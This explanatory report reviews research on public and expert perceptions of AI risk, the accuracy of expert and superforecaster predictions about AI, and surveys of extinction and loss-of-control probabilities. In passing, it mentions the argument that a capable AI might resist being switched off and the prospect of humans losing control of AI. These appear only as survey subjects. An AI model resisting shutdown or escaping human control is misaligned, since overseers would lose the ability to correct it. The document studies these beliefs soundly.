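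Values made a far larger difference. Egalitarian communitarians gave climate change an average of 7.4, and hierarchical individualists gave it 3.15. Higher scores on science and mathematics went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap was widest among those who scored highest. The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

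Kahan and colleagues suggest that people use their knowledge to defend what their friends and coworkers believe. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but an oil worker in Oklahoma or an English professor in Boston could lose their coworkers' goodwill by disagreeing with them about it. People who are good with numbers are better at finding evidence for their group's view and explaining away evidence against it.

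That is one possible reading of a survey taken at a single time, and the researchers asked for experiments to confirm it. Well-informed people may simply follow politics more closely and know better what their side thinks. The correlations within each group are also tiny. Among hierarchical individualists, a correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.5% of the differences in concern. The study gives good reason to doubt that more science teaching would end the dispute over climate change, but much weaker reason to think it would make the dispute worse.

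The pattern does not extend to every technology. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, found large political differences over climate change but none over GM food in the United States. People with higher scientific literacy were clearly less opposed to GM food, but scientific literacy had no significant relationship with rejecting the scientific consensus on climate change. The researchers suspect that on politicised subjects, political loyalty overrides the influence knowledge would otherwise have.

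### Knowing and feeling informed

The nanotechnology surveys asked people how much they had heard about the technology, which measures how informed they felt. Fernbach and colleagues measured felt and actual knowledge separately. In their main survey, 501 American adults rated their opposition to GM food and concern about it from 1 to 7, and then rated how well they understood it. They also judged 15 scientific statements, including one that electrons are smaller than atoms, on a scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". Confident answers scored three points if correct and minus three if wrong.

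For each extra point of opposition, people scored 1.35 points lower on the science questions (possible range −45 to 45) and rated their own understanding 0.26 points higher on the seven-point scale. Moderate opponents who knew more also felt that they knew more, but among the most extreme opponents, those who knew less felt that they understood more.

The results were the same when the researchers asked people about their understanding before asking about their opposition, so participants were not just inflating their knowledge to justify an answer they had already given. The results also held after adjusting for education. Most opponents gave food safety as their main reason, so scientific knowledge was at least relevant to their objection. A survey about gene therapy, in which doctors alter a patient's genes to treat disease, found the same pattern.

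In another survey, of 540 Americans, 500 French people and 519 Germans, people with stronger opposition thought they knew more in all three countries, but they actually knew significantly less only in the United States. In an older European survey, actual knowledge fell as opposition rose in 20 of 25 countries. The paper's title also overstates the link between confidence and opposition. Strong confidence was not confined to opponents, since people with almost no opposition rated their understanding more highly than people with a little.

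These results don't show that teaching genetics would reduce opposition. People who dislike GM food may avoid learning about it, or may read a lot of unreliable material that leaves them feeling well informed. The quiz covered general science and some genetics, but not crop trials or food regulation. Even so, the results give legislators reason to be careful with a constituent's or witness's confidence, because people who felt informed about nanotechnology were more favourable to it, while people who felt informed about GM food were more hostile to it.

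### AI literacy and the appeal of AI

Researchers measure AI literacy with knowledge tests, self-ratings or practical projects, according to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026). People who rate themselves can misjudge how much they know, as Fernbach and colleagues found. So for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave most of their participants multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions on how AI works, where companies use it and how to use it well.

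In seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who know more about AI are less inclined to use it. In a sample of 1,006 Americans chosen to resemble the population, people said whether they would rather have a human or an AI do things such as inventing a recipe or telling a funny story. Each extra correct answer on a 25-question test of AI knowledge went with a preference for AI that was 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale. Most people polled expected the opposite. In four small polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more would want to use AI more, and all 36 executives at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

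Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. People with lower scores were more likely to agree that AI resembles wizardry and to report awe, and these feelings statistically accounted for part of their enthusiasm. The explanation also fits a later experiment, in which the link reversed and high scorers were keener on AI for tasks that people do not think of as distinctively human. But the researchers varied the tasks, not the participants' knowledge, so even this experiment cannot show that learning about AI reduces its appeal.

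Other parts of the evidence are weaker. One of the seven studies compared 27 countries and found less enthusiasm in those with more AI talent, but countries differ in many other ways, and a difference between national averages need not hold between individuals. Another asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed those answers in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* and found that the link between AI literacy and use depended on the tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, literacy made no significant difference in his main analysis, although it did in some versions that used the original study's statistical controls. For image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps, the odds of having tried the tool were about a third lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in literacy.

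Most participants had never used those four kinds of tool. Low scorers were more likely to have tried them, but that doesn't mean they used AI heavily. Careless answers may also explain some of the difference, because someone who ticks boxes at random scores badly on the test and appears to use tools that hardly anyone else uses. The attention check at the start of the survey removed only four people.

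One of the seven studies measured fear as well as enthusiasm, asking its 1,000 participants how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, take away their humanity or weaken their bonds with one another. People with lower AI literacy thought AI was less capable, but they were more interested in AI products and more afraid of AI. Five fewer correct answers out of 17 were associated with about 0.2 points more interest and 0.45 points more fear, each on a seven-point scale. These results match the deficit model's prediction about fear but contradict its prediction about enthusiasm. Polls on whether the public likes using AI are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the public thinks it is.

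### Belief in catastrophe

Only one of the four fear questions, about AI turning against humans, came close to asking about catastrophe, and none asked for a probability. Someone could expect AI to take jobs and weaken human bonds but still put the chance of human extinction near zero, or could enjoy using a chatbot every day and think extinction quite likely.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public talk on AI's dangers at Harvard. Attendees estimated the probability of existential risk, which usually means extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, assuming that companies would develop advanced AI unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less.

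The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and began at 50%, well above even Hinton's estimate, so its answers are weak evidence about the general public. The event also had no comparison group. In their nanotechnology study, Kahan and colleagues avoided asking the same people before and after, because participants may change their answers to seem open-minded. The 20-point rise straight after the talk may have come from the arguments, a wish to be agreeable, or the mood in the hall, and nobody knows how much of it lasted.

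The talk and the test of AI literacy also cover different things. A person can know how a language model learns from text without having heard the argument that a capable system might resist being switched off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that even among AI experts, those who knew a technical term from safety research were much less likely to agree that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. These experts may have studied safety because they were already worried, so the difference doesn't show that studying it made them worried.

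Experiments can separate the two explanations because the researcher decides who receives the information. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed messages presenting AI's environmental effects as good or bad to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. This is good evidence that what people read about AI can change which policies they favour, but not that understanding AI does so, since a one-sided message can change opinions without teaching anyone how the technology works.

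Researchers could find out whether technical knowledge changes belief in catastrophe by offering a course on AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers. Some months later, they would test everyone's knowledge and ask for their estimates of the probability of extinction. They would have to decide whether the course should cover the arguments about extinction or only how the systems work, because the two versions could easily move estimates in opposite directions.

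## How well technical experts forecast new technologies

Specialists can know a technology thoroughly without being able to predict how dangerous it will become. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied experts' errors, and Gary Klein, who had long studied the skill of people such as firefighters and nurses, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The field must have regular patterns, so that the same signs tend to precede the same outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

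A fire commander sees hundreds of burning buildings and learns within minutes whether a floor held. An AI engineer gets feedback nearly as good on some questions, such as whether a change to a model raises its test scores. Nobody has had such feedback on what AI will do to society by 2040, so an engineer who is skilled at predicting test scores can still be a beginner at predicting social effects. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with extreme stakes and slow feedback on accuracy. Skilled intuition depends on good feedback, but an expert who has a well-tested theory can calculate instead, as astronomers do when they predict an eclipse.

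### Political experts and energy costs

Philip Tetlock tested political experts for about two decades, starting in the mid-1980s. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 people who analysed politics or economics for a living. They typically forecast whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. Their forecasts were only slightly better than giving every possible answer the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than experts from other fields. The experts did beat a group of undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, but years of further study seemed to add little. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions forecast better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

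Energy costs should be easier to forecast than politics because they follow more regular patterns. The cost of a technology often falls steadily as manufacturers build more of it. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, checked forecasts from experts and from statistical models based on past data against what several energy technologies actually cost in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. Both underestimated progress in almost every technology.

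The energy experts forecast less accurately than a formula that followed the existing trend, even though the trend was clear. The ranges they gave were also too narrow, like those of the engineers who predicted when an embankment would fail. An expert could in principle beat the formula by anticipating when a trend will change, but most of these experts missed the change in the 2010s, when progress sped up.

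### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. From June to October 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts in relevant fields. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores a few years ahead to human extinction by 2100.

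The tournament had four stages, and participants could revise their forecasts at each one. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next they joined mixed teams, and finally they read another team's reasoning. The institute offered money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that nobody could check for decades, it also paid participants for predicting the others' answers.

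The results below combine the main findings from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the tournament's figures for AI and nuclear war. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
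| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratios were similar, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Part of it may come from a general attitude to danger, or from how people handle very small probabilities.

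The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those most willing to take talk of extinction seriously.

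The estimates may also depend on how the institute asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of dying from lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter for experts and superforecasters.

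Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. If rational people with the same information must reach the same probability, as Kaplan and Garrick hold, months of discussion should have narrowed the gap. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave some practical reasons why it didn't. Replies often took more than a week, many people wrote their notes in haste, and people used comment threads instead of talking to each other. One participant suspected that team loyalty had made people stubborn.

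These complaints suggest that the participants never fully shared their information. But they may also have had little to share that was relevant to their dispute. The people most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 questions about the next few years, but disagreed about where those events would eventually lead.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the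 tournament.

So the participants knew something that educated laypeople did not. Yet the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still did not beat the trend rule, but it improved accuracy much more than choosing experts over superforecasters, or the reverse, would have. A committee with twenty specialists to consult would probably do better to collect their estimates separately and take the median than to rely on the most impressive specialist.

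The experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters underestimated AI by more. On four AI questions, three about standard tests and one about a mathematics competition, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and the superforecasters 9.7%. On climate technology, the experts made the larger errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

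Specialists may expect their own field to move fast, which could explain the results on both subjects. This expectation would make their forecasts more accurate in a fast-moving field and less accurate in a slow one. If so, the experts' better record on AI reflects general optimism about technology as much as insight into AI, but a handful of questions is too few to settle this.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run warnings to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A weak correlation could have gone undetected, because there were 38 questions and only some were about AI. For now, a specialist's good record on near-term questions gives a legislator little reason to prefer that specialist's estimate of extinction risk.

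### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The competition was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2022 the experts had given this an 8.6% probability and the superforecasters 2.3%. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, comes to

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

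A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so the experts and superforecasters both did very badly, though the experts did slightly better. The experts assigned the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is modest evidence in the experts' favour.

One surprise is only modest evidence, and it can't show whether the experts' 8.6% or the superforecasters' 2.3% is the better probability to give events of this kind. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 2.3% chance will see about one in 43 of them happen. If the two groups had given the same forecasts on 18 such questions and only one of the events had happened, the superforecasters would have scored better on each of the other 17 by about 0.007. The total Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been almost equal (0.961 for the experts and 0.964 for the superforecasters).

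The other three AI questions add less evidence than they seem to, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. A forecaster who misjudged that pace would have missed on all four.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a longer study, in which it questions the same people about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the experts are economists or people who work on policy, and they may never have built an AI system. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been keen participants in earlier research.

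The public usually expected less progress than the experts. Among 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress, the public expected less in 71%, more in 21% and about the same in 9%. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. The 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions, asked for several dates and levels of confidence. The two groups' views overlapped a great deal. If one expert and one member of the public were picked at random, the expert would expect faster progress only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half.

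Profession made almost no difference to the experts' forecasts. The researchers compared the four kinds of expert with one another 408 times and found significant differences in 32 cases, when chance alone would have produced about 20. Economists were not unusually sceptical, despite their reputation, and company employees were not unusually optimistic. Each group was small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. But experts disagreed widely within every profession. A committee that invites one economist and one engineer to get two points of view may find that they agree, or that they disagree for reasons unrelated to their training.

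Experts who agreed to take part may differ from those who declined. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered the first survey, while people working at leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. The researchers weighted the results to match the invited group, and the main findings hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how strongly people feel about AI.

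Murphy and colleagues at first misreported one of their headline results, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which it outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The answers were forecasts of a vote, and someone can be certain that a party will win 23% of the vote while giving it no chance of winning the election. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The 28% for the "slow" scenario needs the same correction. Even that scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, so the 28% was not a forecast of stagnation.

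Few of the panel's questions have answers yet, but the early results resemble those from the tournament. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five years earlier than the median forecast, though the score rested on five correct answers out of 15, so luck played some part.

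The experts have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The scale compares AI with earlier technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. In the tournament, months of argument had barely changed either group's forecasts. Nine months of visible progress in AI may have been more persuasive, although the tournament's sharpest dispute was about extinction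 and this question was about impact of any kind.

The median expert and the median superforecaster also both gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system had to outperform all but the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. If it happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

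In the same survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public forecast that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The pattern varied across particular effects.

| Expected effect on people | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

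The experts disagreed with the public about thinking but answered much as the public did about friendship, a subject on which an AI researcher's training has no direct bearing. A positive answer about the country as a whole also does not mean that the respondent considers AI safe, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still give some probability to a disaster, as many AI researchers do in surveys.

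### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The panel's forecasts about mathematics could be checked sooner than most of its members expected. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The experts' figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

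| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

Superforecasters, the public and all four kinds of expert gave broadly similar answers. The median answers for 2030 were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

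An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, appeared in November 2026, four years before a deadline that the median expert had thought AI would probably miss. One panellist, citing his or her own expertise as a mathematician, had written that current AI seemed unable to do such creative work at all. Many of the more optimistic forecasters had relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Others dismissed such remarks as salesmanship. Discounting an interested party's claims is usually sensible, but here it made forecasts less accurate.

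The low figures for 2027 are weaker evidence of error than they look, because the Clay institute recognises a solution only after at least two years have passed since publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 2027 a probability of only 2% because of this rule, but gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Many other panellists also mentioned the rule, so their answers reflect the waiting period as well as their expectations of AI.

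The rule could also produce a strange score, because a proof published in November 2026 cannot satisfy it before November 2028. If the panel's organisers apply the rule, the answer for 2027 will be "no", and the median expert's 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 even though the proof already existed. If they accept an earlier announcement from the Clay institute, the same forecast will score 0.81. For 2030, assuming the proof counts by then, the median expert's 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. A legislator comparing forecasters' records needs to know what counted as success for each question.

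### Capabilities and harm

Nearly all of these scored questions are about what AI can do. A forecast of harm also depends on whether anyone would use AI's abilities to cause damage, whether the system would stay under control, whether safeguards would hold and how well people would respond. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong at a similar step, in going from what AI can do to what effect it would have.

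Suppose two forecasters both put the probability of artificial general intelligence this century at 80%. One puts the chance of extinction if it arrives at 0.5% and the other at 5%, so their overall estimates are 0.4% and 4%. If they also agree about every AI test before it arrives, their forecasting scores will be identical for decades and won't resolve the tenfold disagreement.

A survey scored by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows that forecasters can be less accurate about AI's consequences than about its capabilities. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Their median forecasts on tests of ability were good. They expected the best model to solve 40% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it solved 40.7%. Their worst forecast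 among the five tests was in cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%.

The forecasters were less accurate about what happened outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Even that rating measures what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone has done it. Three-quarters of the forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, but their scores don't show whether that estimate is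 too high.

Accurate forecasts of capabilities still matter for judging risk. A person may think AI is safe because it will stay too weak to do much damage, and rapid progress removes that reason. Any superforecaster in the tournament who put extinction from AI near 0.38% because they expected slow progress should now raise the estimate. One who gave the same number because they expected people to keep control of even very capable systems has no such reason to change it. A legislator can't tell from the percentage alone which reason a forecaster had, and so has to ask.

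More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Some concern harm more directly, such as how many international health emergencies will each have killed at least 10,000 people by then. Experts and superforecasters both predicted about two, so the answer will give little reason to believe one group over the other.

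## What AI specialists believe about AI's risks, and where the public differs

We can't yet tell from forecasting records whose estimate of AI's dangers to trust, but legislators still hear from witnesses and newspapers what "AI experts" believe. Several research teams have asked specialists directly, and the answers depend a good deal on whom the researchers counted as a specialist, how they worded the questions and when they asked.

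*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2024. In August, 5,410 American adults from a randomly recruited panel answered the first, and 1,013 experts answered the second between August and October. The experts all lived in the United States, did work related to AI, and had spoken or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences covered ethics, business and government as well as research, so some of the experts may never have built an AI system.

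| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be bad for the United States over the next 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a good effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
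| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

AI experts and the public differed widely on work and the country's future, but had similar views on false information and bias. Their views on elections were also close, though the experts were slightly more pessimistic, with 61% expecting AI to harm elections compared with 50% of the public.

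The experts' optimism about work did not extend to every job. About three-quarters of both the experts and the public expected fewer cashiers, and 62% of the experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Half of the experts thought AI could already drive people around better than professional drivers, compared with 19% of the public. People who think highly of a technology have reason to expect it to do more, and therefore to eliminate more jobs in some trades.

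Among the experts, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much, about the same share as among the public.

Men and women disagreed more among the experts than among the public. In the expert group, 63% of men and 36% of women said AI's effect on the country would be good, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. Such imbalances are an old problem in comparing experts with the public, but this one explains little of the gap in optimism. If half of the experts had been women, about 50% of all the experts would have been optimistic, still far above the public's 17%.

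### What the disagreement is about

General questions can't show whether the public sees AI's harms as more likely than experts do, more severe, or less worth accepting. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked about each of these separately. The respondents were 1,100 German residents and 119 academics who worked on AI, mostly in Germany. According to *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), the survey took place in early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old.

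Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. For each statement, they rated how likely the outcome was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100, so the likelihood ratings are not probabilities.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likely (experts / public) | Risky (experts / public) | Good overall (experts / public) |
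|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | −63 / −47 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | −4 / −20 |

The public and the experts differed most over likelihood when judging the destruction of humanity and the loss of control over AI, and over risk when judging self-driving cars. Both groups thought AI would probably destroy many jobs and gave this almost the same risk rating, but the public thought it would be bad and the experts were close to neutral. More information about AI might bring the groups closer on the chance of losing control, but it is less likely to settle whether a country should accept mass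 redundancies.

However, the experts gave higher risk ratings than the public did to AI that knows everything about them and to AI that writes scientific articles on its own, which would affect their own profession. Across all the statements, a high usefulness rating raised the experts' overall judgement about three times as much as a high risk rating lowered it. For the public, it was about twice as much.

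Single rows of the table are less reliable than the averages, because only about 25 experts rated each statement. The researchers also found many of the experts through their own contacts, and 11 of the 119 claimed only a basic knowledge of AI. Respondents also seem to have let likelihood affect their risk ratings, although they had already answered a separate question about likelihood. The experts gave "destroys humanity" a much lower risk rating than "knows everything about me", presumably because they thought the former so unlikely.

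Averages can also hide people who see both large risks and large benefits. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard looked for such people in a 2025 study, sorting 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the American public into five profiles. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports the results.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
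| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be simply positive, but twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive. An ambivalent scientist could honestly give a committee an optimistic answer about benefits and an alarming one about risks, so the committee's impression would depend on which it asked about.

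### One greatest worry, or a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed researchers who had recently published AI papers, including some social scientists who study AI, and analysed 4,260 replies from 92 countries. They compared the answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics.

The two groups disagreed widely about AI's benefits. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when asked to pick harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less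 social contact.

This agreement is informative, but the comparison is rough. The researchers answered a year later than the public and came from all over the world, although those based in Britain gave similar answers to the rest. Both groups also chose from a list that the statistics agency had written for the public, so people who would have named quite different harms may have ticked the same boxes.

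Of the researchers, 3,718 also answered an open question about what worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that most researchers think of AI as a normal technology and that public debate gives too much attention to extinction.

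The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), though someone who fears losing control of AI could fall into any of these categories. Adding all four to existential risk gives a total of at most 12%, which is still a small minority but over three times the original figure. The total would be lower if some answers were in two categories.

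In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey was for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-term effects. In one question, they asked how probable it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%.

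The two surveys can both be right. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century and a 95% chance that faked videos mislead voters at the next election. She would give 10% if asked for the probability of catastrophe, but she may well name faked videos if asked what worries her most, because they are almost certain, close, and something she can act on. If 97 out of 100 researchers thought like her and the other three named extinction, the median risk in one survey would be 10%, and 3% of respondents in the other would put existential risk first.

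The example doesn't show that people mean the probabilities they give. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, far more than any election is likely to cause. If she worried in proportion to expected deaths, she would name extinction. Perhaps people worry more about what is near and likely. Or perhaps she wrote 10% only because the form required a number, and doesn't believe it the way she believes her election forecast.

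For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI's harms, including policy advisers and governance specialists, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Every expert also picked the three risks that concerned them most.

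The experts estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments took no further action, the highest figure among the five most severe risks. Yet only 21.6% of the panel put dangerous capabilities among their top three concerns. Careless over-reliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the concerns. So a panel's concerns may not match its own estimates of harm. The comparison is imperfect, because only experts who claimed knowledge of a risk estimated its severity, while the whole panel chose top concerns.

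The threshold for a catastrophe was also far below extinction. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Even with sensible precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. People who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may put a few in the catastrophe box out of caution, which would raise all the figures.

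### The case against each question

O'Donovan and colleagues criticised the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as though they had special insight into the future. They argued that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided scientists are, and keeps them from describing risk in other ways. They also pointed out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

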